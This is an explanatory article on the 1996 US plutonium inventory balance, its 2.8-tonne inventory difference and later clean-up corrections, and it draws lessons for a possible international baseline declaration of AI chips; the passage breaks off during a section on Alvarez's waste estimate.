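# Honest Error in National Inventory Declarations: The 1996 US Plutonium Balance and the AI Chip Baseline

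## What an inventory declaration is, and why honest books do not balance

An inventory declaration is a government's statement of how much of a controlled item or material it holds and, usually, where it keeps it. States make these declarations under arms control agreements, for missiles, chemical agents or nuclear material. Governments occasionally publish one that no treaty requires, as the United States did in 1996 for plutonium, one of the two metals that states use to make nuclear explosives.

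Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the US plutonium figures at a press conference on 6 February 1996, according to *United States Plutonium Production, Acquisition, and Utilization* (1996), a paper on the project. They appeared in *Plutonium*, the Department of Energy's history of the government's stock from 1944 to September 1994. Much of the data had been secret until then. The department, which owns the US weapons plants, wanted to inform the public and hoped other countries would publish similar data.

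The US government's plutonium account did not balance. The Department of Energy reported that the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes (a tonne is 1,000 kg) and had 99.5 tonnes left in stock. Nuclear tests, waste, reactor use, radioactive decay and transfers to others explained about 9.2 tonnes of the difference. The other 2.8 tonnes, roughly 2.5 percent of everything acquired, appeared in the department's books but matched no physical plutonium. *Plutonium Removals*, the department's chapter on what left the stock, lists this quantity separately as "inventory differences". Inside Defense reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that manages the weapons stockpile, has since lowered the figure to 2.4 tonnes.

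The 2.8-tonne gap is a modest share of the stock but a large amount of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, plans its inspections around the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might make one nuclear explosive, allowing for material wasted in manufacturing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the US gap came to 350 significant quantities. Yet nobody had shown that anyone took any of it, and the department reported that no incident had ever arisen under the federal laws against stealing such material.

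### Why agreements begin with a baseline

A *baseline declaration* is a state's first full statement of what it holds. Inspectors compare every later statement and count against it. The IAEA describes state declarations as the basis for its verification work. When inspectors visit a plant, they first work out its *book inventory*, the quantity that should be there according to the records, by taking the last measured stock, adding what has come in since and subtracting what has gone out. A mistake in the starting figure therefore carries into each later one until somebody measures the stock again and notices.

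Suppose a state overlooks 50 kg of plutonium in an old storeroom when it makes its baseline declaration. For years, every inspection of the declared stock agrees with the books. Then staff clear out the storeroom, and the state has 50 kg more than it declared. Inspectors have to decide whether the extra plutonium comes from an old oversight or secret production. The opposite mistake is just as awkward, because a state that declares 50 kg too much at the start will later seem to have lost 50 kg it never had.

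Inspectors are even worse off with no baseline at all. Some countries with very little nuclear material have an agreement with the IAEA called a small quantities protocol. The original version suspends the country's duty to submit an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify on the ground. In August 2025 the IAEA told its member states that its ability to reach a sound annual conclusion about these countries is "significantly affected".

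A baseline can be incorrect, incomplete or both. It is *correct* if what the state has declared is true, for example if the drum in room 12 really holds 3 kg. It is *complete* if the state has left nothing out. A declaration can be entirely correct and still omit a lot. Testing correctness and completeness takes different kinds of inspection, because an inspector can check a declared item by going to its location and weighing or counting, but can only find undeclared items by searching places for which the state has declared nothing.

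The IAEA's model agreement, which states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has always covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, which was under such an agreement. In 1995 the agency's governing board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, according to a Department of Energy (2021) timeline of safeguards.

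### The balance equation

A *material balance* is the account that sets what should be there against what is there. It has one equation:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − removals − physical inventory

The first three terms on the right make up the book inventory. The last term is the *physical inventory*, the quantity that staff find by measuring or counting. The *inventory difference* is the book inventory minus the physical inventory, so a positive difference means staff found less than the records showed.

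The 1996 totals start from an opening stock of zero in 1944. Receipts were 111.4 tonnes, removals with a known cause were 9.2, and the physical inventory was 99.5. The equation then gives an inventory difference of 2.7 tonnes, rather than the department's 2.8, because the published figures are rounded.

American accountants called this quantity *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, until 1978, and the IAEA still does. The new American term also covered less, since the older MUF figures had at various times included accidental losses and *normal operating losses*, which are material that a plant deliberately writes off as waste because it cannot recover it at reasonable cost. By 1996 the Department of Energy had removed these losses from most of its historical data, and it therefore warned readers that an inventory difference does not necessarily represent a loss.

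A small invented example shows how the difference can arise without theft. A plant processes plutonium for a year, and its staff are honest and reasonably careful.

| | True amount (kg) | Recorded amount (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Receipts | 100.0 | 101.0 |
| Shipments out | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Waste | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 218.5 | 217.8 |

Three things went wrong. The scale that weighed the incoming plutonium read 1 percent high, so the plant recorded 101 kg when it received 100. Plutonium in waste drums is hard to measure, and the staff underestimated it by half a kilogram. At the end of the year, 0.7 kg was still stuck inside pipes and ducts, where the people taking the physical inventory could not see it. Plutonium stuck this way is called *holdup*.

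The book inventory is 200.0 + 101.0 − 80.0 − 1.0 = 220.0 kg. The physical inventory is 217.8 kg. The inventory difference is 2.2 kg, which is a little over a quarter of a significant quantity and equals the sum of the three errors (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.7).

### What the difference does and does not reveal

Of those 2.2 kg, 1.0 kg never existed outside the records, 0.7 kg is still in the building, and 0.5 kg went to the waste dump without a proper entry. In real accounts, too, it can be unclear whether a discrepancy is a recording error or actual plutonium. At Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington State, a 1974 estimate put 0.4 tonnes more plutonium in the waste than the site had written off as normal operating losses. The Department of Energy said that either the site had reported some waste twice, or the extra plutonium was real and had probably been recorded earlier as an inventory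 difference.

A positive difference could still be the result of theft. If the plant's measurements had all been perfect and a thief had taken 2.2 kg, the balance would have shown the same number. The IAEA glossary lists "diversion into MUF" as a concealment method, in which a state or an insider removes material and relies on others to attribute the shortfall to measurement error. The Department of Energy likewise wrote that it would not be prudent to dismiss the possibility of theft, and that it and its contractors investigated each difference and checked it against records of security breaches. The IAEA treats a significant inventory difference as a "possible anomaly", which is a reason to investigate, though some of these differences will have innocent explanations.

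Whether a difference is surprising depends first on what inspectors are counting. The IAEA distinguishes accounts of separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, from accounts of bulk material, such as powders and solutions. In an item account the difference should be zero, and any other result points to a problem, perhaps a bookkeeping mistake. The agency expects a nonzero difference in a bulk account, because every measurement carries some uncertainty and processing leaves material behind. Plant operators therefore estimate how large a difference their instruments alone could produce, and test the actual difference against that estimate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear plants, describes the same kind of statistical test. Small errors also add up over the years, so the total difference in a long account can be larger than in any single year.

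An inventory difference of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors can cancel. If the same plant has the same three errors and its year-end scale also reads 1 percent high, the staff record 220.0 kg instead of 217.8 kg, and the inventory difference is zero to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The records now contain four errors instead of three, and they total 4.4 kg when their signs are ignored. If the year-end scale had read 2 percent high, the plant would have shown a difference of about −2.2 kg, which accountants call a gain, though nobody had brought in any extra plutonium.

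The US figure of 2.8 tonnes is a net total over fifty years and many sites, so gains in one place or year offset shortfalls in others. Nobody can work out the size of the individual errors from that total.

For a list of separate objects, *net error* is the number of omissions minus the number of double counts, and *gross error* is the sum of the two. Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 objects, and the clerk who lists them misses 300 and enters 280 others twice. The list has 9,980 entries, so its net error is 20, or 0.2 percent, and it will look excellent to anyone who compares only the totals. Its gross error is 580, or 5.8 percent. An inspector who picks 100 objects at random from the shelves and looks each one up will find that about three are missing from the list.

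A negotiator who wants to know roughly how much a state has can accept a large gross error if it mostly cancels. The same error is a problem for an inspector who finds an unlisted object and wants to know whether the state hid it, because unlisted objects are fairly common when an honest list has 300 omissions. Omissions are failures of completeness and double counts are failures of correctness, but the two offset each other in a comparison of totals.

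### A baseline for AI chips

The same questions would arise if governments agreed to limit or monitor the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). An *AI chip* is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centers. A chip baseline would be a state's list of its AI chips, with the owner and location of each. No treaty currently contains such a baseline, and no state is internationally obliged to compile one.

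*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor how their owners use them. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They chose to control chips because chips are expensive and specialized, and because developers need thousands of them for the most advanced models. To avoid relying on each state's own word, the treaty would supplement mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at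 short notice.

Chips differ widely in speed, so a bare count would mislead. The usual solution is to count in *H100-equivalents*, which express an AI chip's computing speed as a multiple of the speed of the H100, a data-center chip made by the American company Nvidia. A thousand chips that each run twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100-equivalents. Converting to this unit adds a source of error. If a clerk enters the wrong model for those thousand chips, the list will still have the right number of chips but the wrong amount of computing power.

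The draft treaty would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even a small percentage error in a national inventory could be many times that limit. For a hypothetical state with one million H100-equivalents, an error of 0.1 percent is 1,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 62 groups of the permitted size. Similarly, 0.1 percent of the 1994 US plutonium stock would be about 100 kg, or twelve significant quantities of 8 kg each. But 8 kg of plutonium might be enough for a bomb, while 16 chips are far too few to train a leading AI model. Scher and colleagues use the 16-chip figure to decide which chips need monitoring.

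*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, considers a larger scale, with thousands of chips running for months. Its division of the inspectors' task closely follows the nuclear division between correctness and completeness. Inspectors would check that the declared uses of computing power are what the state claims and that nothing is undeclared. The second check means accounting for all the use of known data centers and making sure that nobody has hidden other data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Many of the technologies the paper describes for this do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them under pressure. Chips have a clear advantage over plutonium because they are separate objects and leave no residue inside pipes. By the IAEA's rule for items, the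 difference in a chip account ought to be zero.

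## The 1996 US plutonium balance

The Department of Energy released its plutonium figures in stages. In December 1993 it declassified the stocks at eight sites, a total of 33.5 tonnes. In June 1994, at one of Secretary O'Leary's Openness Initiative press conferences, the department announced an inventory difference of 2,735.8 kg, and she promised a fuller account. The main new figure in that account, the 1996 history, was the 66.1 tonnes in nuclear weapons and at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles them. The department wrote that the end of the Cold War had allowed the government to reconsider what had to stay secret, and that openness was essential to public trust.

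Almost all of the data came from the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, the government's accounting database for nuclear material. Where it had gaps, staff turned to old reports and memoranda. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), which updates the 1996 history, describes the source data as paper records going back to the early 1940s and electronic data collected regularly since the late 1960s. The plants typically recorded hundreds of thousands of transactions a year. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the weapons plants, first automated its accounts. Many records, particularly those from before that year, survive only as summaries, so nobody could rebuild the early decades entry by entry. The department warned that it might revise its figures.

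### The balance line by line

The account covers plutonium that the Department of Energy owns, including what the Department of Defense holds in weapons. It excludes plutonium in waste and plutonium owned by commercial power companies. The Department of Energy reported the following totals.

| 1944 to 30 September 1994 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Government production reactors | 103.4 |
| Other government reactors | 0.6 |
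| Bought or received from US industry | 1.7 |
| Received from foreign countries | 5.7 |
| **Total acquired** | **111.4** |
| Nuclear tests and wartime use | 3.4 |
| Waste (normal operating losses) | 3.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 |
| Fission and transmutation | 1.2 |
| Decay and other removals | 0.4 |
| Transfers to foreign countries | 0.7 |
| Transfers to US industry | 0.1 |
| **Total removed** | **12.0** |
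| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| **Stock on 30 September 1994** | **99.5** |

Most of the plutonium came from two sites. According to the Department of Energy's chapter *Plutonium Acquisitions*, nine reactors at Hanford made 67.4 tonnes and five at Savannah River, in South Carolina, made 36.1 tonnes (the sum differs from the table because of rounding). Britain supplied 5.4 tonnes between 1959 and 1980 in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kg of tritium, a form of hydrogen used to boost nuclear explosions.

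The 3.4 tonnes removed for tests and war went into 1,030 nuclear tests and the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The waste included old piping, contaminated laundry and liquids sent to tanks and settling ponds. Reactors burned some plutonium as fuel or turned it into other elements, which the department records as fission and transmutation. Some loss to decay is unavoidable, since half of any quantity of plutonium-241, one of the metal's isotopes, turns into americium about every 14 years. Most of the plutonium sent abroad was for breeder reactor research in continental Europe, Japan and Britain.

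Subtracting the 12.0 tonnes of removals from the 111.4 tonnes acquired leaves 99.4 tonnes, and the Department of Energy added 0.1 tonne to reach the stock it reported. In its notes, the department attributed the adjustment to transactions that remain classified and to its rounding of every line. The classified transactions are Department of Defense losses and exchanges of plutonium with foreign governments under military agreements. Readers cannot tell how much of the 0.1 tonne comes from each source. Rounding alone could account for all of it, because the table has eleven lines of acquisitions and removals and each may be off by up to 50 kg.

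The balance lists the inventory difference among the removals although, as far as anyone knows, nobody removed that plutonium. Accountants calculated the difference as whatever remained after they had entered everything else, so the balance had to close, even if other entries were wrong. An error in any of those entries changes the 2.8-tonne difference by the same amount. The production figure matters most because it is so large. If Hanford's reactors had actually made 1 percent less plutonium than the books recorded, 0.67 tonnes of the inventory difference would be plutonium that never existed.

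An error of that kind is possible because nobody can weigh plutonium as it forms inside a reactor. Operators calculated how much they had made, and the department later adjusted some years' production to match what the chemical plants recovered from the fuel. *Plutonium and tritium produced in the Hanford Site production reactors*, a report by the Westinghouse Hanford Company, which ran the site, compares total production in the accounting records with an independent calculation based on the heat the reactors generated, and tries to resolve any disagreement. This check should catch a large bookkeeping mistake but is less useful against a small bias, since the calculation relies on conversion factors that have errors of their own. *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a critique from the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, blames gaps in the records of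 the first 25 years for continuing doubt about how much plutonium the government made and how much it threw away.

### Where and when the difference arose

The department published one cumulative inventory difference for each major site. Its 2012 update makes it possible to work out the two largest, because it contains both the 2009 values and the changes since 1994. Hanford stood at 1,134 kg in 2009 after a fall of 132 kg, so it had 1,266 kg in 1994. Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for weapons, stood at 0.9 tonnes after a fall of 0.3. (These two reductions, which came from clean-up work, account for the later national figure of 2.4 tonnes.)

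| Site | Inventory difference in 1994 (tonnes) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 1.27 | 45% |
| Rocky Flats | about 1.2 | 43% |
| All other sites and companies | about 0.3 | 12% |

Hanford's difference was 1.9 percent of the plutonium it produced. Savannah River produced more than half as much plutonium as Hanford, but even if all of the remaining 0.3 tonnes had arisen there, its difference would have been under 1 percent of production. One likely reason is that Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944 and Savannah River's in December 1953, when the industry had nearly ten years' more experience. Rocky Flats produced no plutonium. Its workers shaped metal from elsewhere and recovered the scrap, so they had to measure the same plutonium repeatedly, in forms that made this difficult.

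The department also reported that 68 percent of the difference, about 1.9 tonnes, arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and the computer codes for predicting reactor output were less accurate than in the 1990s. Lower accuracy is a plausible explanation, but the plants were also busier in the early period. Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton University, points out that production peaked in 1964 and that nine of the fourteen production reactors shut down between 1964 and 1971. If about two-thirds of all the plutonium handling took place before the late 1960s, a 68 percent share of the difference would be expected even if accuracy had not improved. To show an improvement, one would need the difference per tonne processed in each year.

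The other 32 percent is about 0.9 tonnes, or roughly 35 kg a year from the late 1960s to 1994. It accumulated while the accounts were automated and instruments were getting better, so poor early technology cannot explain it.

### The department's seven explanations

The Department of Energy listed seven causes of the inventory difference but gave no quantities for them. It referred readers to a 1977 report and its periodic updates for figures by year and site. One update, the department's *Semi-Annual Report on Strategic Special Nuclear Material Inventory Differences* (1978), covers April to September 1977 and gives real examples of several of the causes. Some are gains, in which staff found more material than the books showed. One concerns enriched uranium, which the department accounted for in the same way.

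1. Holdup is hard to measure. Contractors at Hanford used new gamma-ray and neutron detectors on equipment inside more than 40 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves. Nobody had previously been able to measure this plutonium without taking the equipment apart. The result was a gain of 35.9 kg.
2. Plutonium occurs in many mixtures. An instrument that staff have calibrated on clean powder can give a wrong reading for the same amount of plutonium in ash or sludge, because the other ingredients absorb some of the radiation. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, blamed part of its 1977 difference on measurements of "complex residues".
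3. Repeated measurements vary. If a technician weighs the same can of plutonium five times, the readings may differ by a gram or so, and the books will contain only one of them.
4. For some material there is no accurate method. Plutonium inside a used fuel element is an example, since operators have to calculate the amount until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel. Savannah River had a gain of 11.7 kg in 1977, which the department attributed to the imprecision of these calculations. At a plant in Idaho, staff had assumed that certain uranium fuel produced no plutonium at all, and then recovered some from it.
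5. Plutonium in waste is thinly spread. A drum may hold a few grams among gloves, rags and broken pipe. If 10,000 drums each contained 10 g more than the label stated, 100 kg would have left the plant without appearing in the waste records.
6. Spills can leave material that nobody measures. When workers collected a spill and measured it, the department recorded an accidental loss, and it counted only 4.5 kg of these in fifty years. Any spilled plutonium that they did not measure became part of the inventory difference.
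7. People make mistakes in recording, reporting and rounding. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, showed a 13.5 kg shortfall of enriched uranium in 1977. Part of the reason was that staff had earlier entered disagreements between the sender's and the receiver's measurements as normal operating losses, and had to move them to the inventory difference.

Holdup, unmeasured spills and waste whose plutonium content staff have underestimated always leave the physical inventory below the books. Scatter in repeated weighings is as likely to produce a gain as a shortfall, and whether it could add up to anything like 2.8 tonnes depends on how errors combine over many measurements. A shortfall this large seems more likely to come from causes that only produce shortfalls.

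The Hanford gain is the best evidence on the list because the contractors found the plutonium. Until then, those 35.9 kg had presumably been part of the site's shortfall while sitting in its own equipment. For most of the other differences explained in the 1978 report, site staff named the measurement problem that seemed the most likely cause.

### Two accounts of the same waste

Underestimated waste would be an innocent explanation for much of the shortfall, so it matters how well the department knew what was in its waste. Its database contained two different figures for the plutonium in waste, 3.4 tonnes that accountants had written off as normal operating losses and 3.9 tonnes in the waste accounts.

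The Department of Energy explained that the two figures served different purposes. Safeguards staff estimated how much plutonium left the guarded stock, while waste managers estimated how much lay in tanks and burial grounds because they were responsible for health and the environment. Each group made its own measurements, and nobody had needed to reconcile the results because the government had designed the database for safeguards.

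About 0.1 tonne of the gap arises because the waste accounts include plutonium from the Navy and from commercial plants, mainly two fuel factories in Tennessee and Oklahoma. This plutonium did not come from the government's own production sites, so it was never among their operating losses.

The remaining 0.4 tonne is the amount by which Hanford's 1974 waste estimate exceeded its earlier write-offs. In the early 1970s sites began reporting details of the plutonium in their waste, and at most of them direct measurements confirmed the earlier write-offs. Hanford was the exception, and the Department of Energy could not tell from the site's records whether the excess was a double count or real plutonium. Further analysis by the department supported the higher estimate. The department also noted that the two sets of figures had moved closely together since 1974, so the discrepancy dates from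 Hanford's first thirty years. By 1994 the site had written off 1.1 tonnes, while the department listed 1,522 kg in the site's waste: 875 kg in solid-waste burial grounds, 455 kg in tanks, and 192 kg in trenches, ponds and drainage pits.

If the extra 0.4 tonne is real, about a third of Hanford's inventory difference, and a seventh of the national one, was lying in the site's own tanks and burial grounds. If it is a double count, Hanford's 1,266 kg still needs another explanation. The department favored the higher waste estimate but left the inventory difference at 2.8 tonnes, so the published balance may well overstate how much plutonium was unexplained. (The department has since raised its waste estimates further.)

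Other government sources gave yet more figures. The department's Integrated Database, which tracked waste volumes, counted every isotope of plutonium, whereas the accounting system's waste data covered only the fissile material. It also did not separate waste still under guard from waste that sites had already buried. The department set up a working group to consider merging the systems.

The two accounts in the 1996 history agreed for Los Alamos, at about 0.6 tonnes. But *Watchdogs* (2004), an article on the website Military.com, quotes a letter in which campaign groups cited a 1996 memorandum by senior energy officials. According to the letter, the department's figure for the plutonium the laboratory had sent to waste was 610 kg, and the laboratory's own figure was 1,375 kg. The groups complained that Los Alamos had never explained the 765 kg difference, which they called the equivalent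 of 150 nuclear weapons.

The higher figure, 1,375 kg, is hard to fit into the national balance. Only about 0.3 tonnes of the inventory difference arose outside Hanford and Rocky Flats. If the higher figure were correct, Los Alamos would have thrown away far more plutonium than its books had ever shown as missing, unless gains at other sites offset a larger shortfall there. An error in the 1,375 kg seems more likely, though an error in Los Alamos's recorded receipts would also fit. The department kept 610 kg as its 1994 figure in the 2012 update.

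### The case against theft

The department's argument against theft rested partly on the pattern across sites. It observed that the contractors that handled the most plutonium also had the largest differences. Measurement error would produce this pattern, since a plant that measures more plutonium accumulates more error. The site figures roughly agree, with a much larger difference at Hanford than at Savannah River. But the amount of plutonium handled does not fully explain the gap, because Savannah River's difference was smaller even in proportion to what it made.

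Theft could produce a similar pattern, however. A thief who understood the accounts would prefer a busy plant, where a missing kilogram attracts less attention. A theft large enough to matter could also be too small to affect the comparison between sites. One significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is 0.6 percent of Hanford's inventory difference and 0.3 percent of the national one.

The department's other main argument was based on security records, which it checked alongside each inventory difference. If investigators found no sign of a breach, they considered deliberate removal less likely. Field offices and headquarters also audited the contractors' explanations, the law required the department to tell the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) immediately of any evidence of theft, and the government could pay rewards for information.

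This is good evidence against theft on a large scale. To take all 2.8 tonnes in loads of 8 kg, thieves would have had to succeed 350 times without anyone finding a trace. It is much weaker evidence against theft by an employee with legitimate access, who could have carried out small amounts without breaking in. The statistical tests might not have caught this either. The department required an explanation only for differences outside set control limits. If the limit at some plant were 3 kg every six months, an employee could take half a kilogram in each period and have 8 kg after eight years, without necessarily pushing any single balance over the limit.

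The argument is also weaker for some periods and places than for others. About two-thirds of the difference dates from before the late 1960s, and many records from those years survive only in summary. The department acknowledged that measurement accuracy had limited its controls in the early decades. The argument is also weaker for private companies, some of which processed government plutonium and had shortfalls that are part of the 2.8 tonnes. After 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission chose not to impose its own safeguards on private companies, and relied on their financial liability for lost material and on criminal penalties. Bad experiences with them helped persuade it to issue accounting rules in 1967. Their share of the difference must be fairly small unless gains elsewhere mask it, but the 0.3 tonnes that they split with the smaller government sites is still nearly forty significant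 quantities.

The department wrote in 1996 that it and its contractors had always "resolved every inventory difference" to make sure that no theft had occurred. Its own account of Hanford's waste does not support so strong a claim, since it could not determine where 0.4 tonnes had come from. The department was more careful in its 1978 report, where it stated that accounting statistics alone cannot show with absolute certainty that nobody has stolen anything, and that its finding of no significant theft also depended on the absence of physical signs of an attempt. On that combined evidence, thieves almost certainly did not take most of the 2.8 tonnes, but the evidence does not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for one or several bombs.

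All of this concerns theft from the government, but an inspector from another country would also want to know whether the government itself had kept plutonium off the books and labeled it an inventory difference. The United States had little reason to do so in its 1996 balance, because it was declaring 85 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and had already marked 38.2 tonnes of it as surplus. A state that declared only a few dozen kilograms would have much more to gain from hiding a few more. Security records would not help the inspector detect such concealment, because a government does not log it as a breach.

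## What the clean-up of US weapons sites changed

When the US government closed its plutonium plants, crews had to empty the equipment, take it apart and work out what was in decades of waste. Such work turns up plutonium that accountants missed. In June 2012 the Department of Energy published a second balance, with figures to 30 September 2009, mainly because its estimates of the plutonium in waste had risen so much. The inventory difference had fallen from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes.

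Staff recovered the other 0.4 tonnes while they emptied and dismantled Rocky Flats, which closed in 2005, and shut down facilities at Hanford. That left 1.1 tonnes unaccounted for at Hanford, 0.9 at Rocky Flats and about 0.4 at all the other sites combined.

### The drums that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho

A larger correction concerns the plutonium in solid waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970 for burial at a federal laboratory site. Rocky Flats had recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in this waste. Staff from the two sites later re-examined the shipments and arrived at 1,101.2 kg, 3.3 times as much. The Department of Energy published both sets of figures year by year, and the table gives a selection.

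| Fiscal year | First recorded (kg) | Revised (kg) | Revised ÷ recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| 1958 | 4.5 | 54.1 | 12.0 |
| 1960 | 4.4 | 70.3 | 16.0 |
| 1963 | 8.6 | 101.8 | 11.8 |
| 1966 | 31.9 | 153.2 | 4.8 |
| 1967 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 0.8 |
| 1968 | 68.1 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| 1970 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 2.4 |
| **All years, 1954–1970** | **332.5** | **1,101.2** | **3.3** |

If the revised figures are right, the plant recorded only 39 kg of the 483 kg of plutonium it shipped from 1954 to 1963, or about 8 percent. The records then improved, and in 1967 and 1968 the plant wrote off 56 kg too much. The net correction of 769 kg reflects 824 kg of omissions, partly offset by that 56 kg. The ratio of revised to recorded amounts ranges from 16 to 0.4, whereas a single instrument that always read low by the same proportion would have produced a steady ratio.

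The department blamed "significant limitations" in measuring what was inside waste containers in the 1950s and 1960s. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, gives off mostly alpha particles, which cannot get through the wall of a drum. An instrument outside the drum has to detect much fainter gamma rays and neutrons, and the contents of the drum absorb some of those. The plutonium can also be extremely dilute. US rules class waste as "transuranic" (contaminated with elements heavier than uranium) above a concentration that works out at 1.6 milligrams of plutonium-239 per kilogram, according to *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Alvarez, 2011). A drum holding 100 kg of waste at that concentration contains 0.16 grams. Alvarez, a former adviser to the energy secretary, also quotes a 2001 Hanford study which found that the site could measure plutonium in waste much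 less well than in the material entering and leaving its plants.

The plutonium in these drums had already been recorded when it reached Rocky Flats, so any that left without an entry became part of the plant's inventory difference. Adding 769 kg to the waste records should therefore cut the plant's difference from 0.9 tonnes to about 0.1, and the national difference from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6. The department agreed that a lower inventory difference would offset the higher waste figure, but its published balance still gives the national difference as 2.4 tonnes. As a result, the 2012 update counts the same 769 kg twice, once as plutonium buried in Idaho and once as plutonium unaccounted for.

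The correction was also late. The department took the revised figures from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's *A Comprehensive Inventory of Radiological and Nonradiological Contaminants in Waste*, finished in August 1995. Six months later, Secretary O'Leary released the 1996 balance, which still used the old figures. The people who needed to know what was in the ground already had a better number than those who kept the national account. Alvarez explains that nobody systematically updated the accounting database for plutonium once a site had declared it waste.

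There are two reasons for caution about the 1,101 kg. First, the remaining gap at Rocky Flats is small compared with the uncertainty in the waste, and a 12 percent error in the revised figure could double or remove it. Second, and more seriously, Idaho's staff calculated the new figures from information that Rocky Flats supplied, without digging up and measuring every drum. The department did not describe the calculation in its update. If Rocky Flats had estimated the plutonium in its waste partly from what was missing from its books, the close match between the two numbers would be circular.

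### Why plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes

The Department of Energy estimated in 1996 that waste contained 3.9 tonnes of plutonium, and in 2012 that it contained 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase was not due to old mistakes.

| Source of the increase, 1994 to 2009 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| New discards from the guarded stock | 4.4 |
| Rocky Flats waste from before 1970, re-estimated | 0.8 |
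| Hanford's high-level waste tanks, re-estimated | 0.4 |
| A commercial landfill at Hanford, left out in 1996 | 0.1 |
| Other changes | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **5.8** |

The new discards were mainly residues such as scrap and ash, which the plants had stored during the Cold War because recovering the plutonium was cheaper than making more in a reactor. Once the government had more plutonium than it wanted, it reclassified the residues as waste. Rocky Flats alone discarded 3.4 tonnes of plutonium, which it sent to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in a salt bed in New Mexico that opened in 1999. The reclassification accounts for most of the fall in the guarded stock from 99.5 to 95.4 tonnes, but it did not change the inventory difference.

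That leaves about 1.4 tonnes of corrections and additions, almost all of it for Hanford and the Rocky Flats waste in Idaho. At Savannah River the department listed 575 kg in 1994, added 340 kg of new discards, subtracted 138 kg shipped to New Mexico, and reached 777 kg, exactly its 2009 figure. The Los Alamos figures also match to the kilogram. So the old waste estimates changed only for the two sites that had 88 percent of the inventory difference in 1994. This would happen if underestimated waste had caused the difference, but also if nobody had looked as hard at the other sites' waste.

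### Hanford's tanks and trenches

Hanford's waste estimate rose from 1,522 to 2,067 kg, even though the site shipped 481 kg to New Mexico in the meantime. New write-offs from the stock added 390 kg. The landfill added 143 kg, of which only 22 kg came from the government. The Department of Energy raised its figure for solid waste and liquid residues by 110 kg and its figure for the underground tanks by about 380 kg, from 455 to 836. It based the new tank figure on better data about the tanks' contents and on models of particular types of waste. It also warned that all the waste quantities have "a wide margin of uncertainty".

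The clearest physical evidence of bad records at Hanford is a waste trench called 216-Z-9, which Alvarez describes. The trench, about 10 by 20 meters, received liquid from 1955 to 1962 from a plant that recovered plutonium from scrap. According to the operating records, it held about 27 kg of plutonium. Soil samples taken some years after it closed suggested up to 150 kg, with as much as 34.5 grams in a liter of soil. With that much plutonium, flooding might have started a nuclear chain reaction and exposed workers to nearly lethal doses of radiation. In the late 1970s a remotely controlled excavator dug out the top 30 cm, which contained 58 kg. That figure comes from the excavated soil, not from a model or a guess about the past, and is more than twice what the records showed for the whole trench.

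Finding more plutonium in Hanford's waste does not always reduce the inventory difference. The plutonium may never have been in the books, because the department had matched some years' production figures to what the chemical plants recovered. Suppose the reactors made 100 kg, the chemical plant recovered 97 kg, and staff thought the waste contained 1 kg when it contained 3 kg. If the department therefore recorded production as 98 kg, the other 2 kg were never in the account, so no inventory could show them as missing. If the department later finds them in a tank, it should raise the production figure.

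The 2001 Hanford study that Alvarez quotes concluded that the waste contained considerably more material from the reactors than the separation plants had recorded as lost. The plutonium at the scrap plant beside 216-Z-9, by contrast, had already been through the separation plants and had presumably been recorded. According to Alvarez, about 86 percent of the plutonium-bearing liquid that Hanford released to the ground came from the area around the plant that turned separated plutonium into metal and oxide. The tanks mostly received waste from separation. Corrections to the soil estimates therefore probably shrink the inventory difference, while corrections to the tank estimates may only mean that the reactors made more plutonium than anyone recorded.

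### Alvarez's estimate of 12.7 tonnes

Alvarez argued that the official waste figures were still much too low. He published his estimate through the Institute for Policy Studies in July 2010, and *Science & Global Security* printed the paper the following year. He added up the department's technical data on waste at each site and got a total of 12.7 tonnes of plutonium: 7.9 in solid waste that the department planned to put in the New Mexico repository, 2.7 in high-level waste, and 2.1 in buried waste or old buildings.

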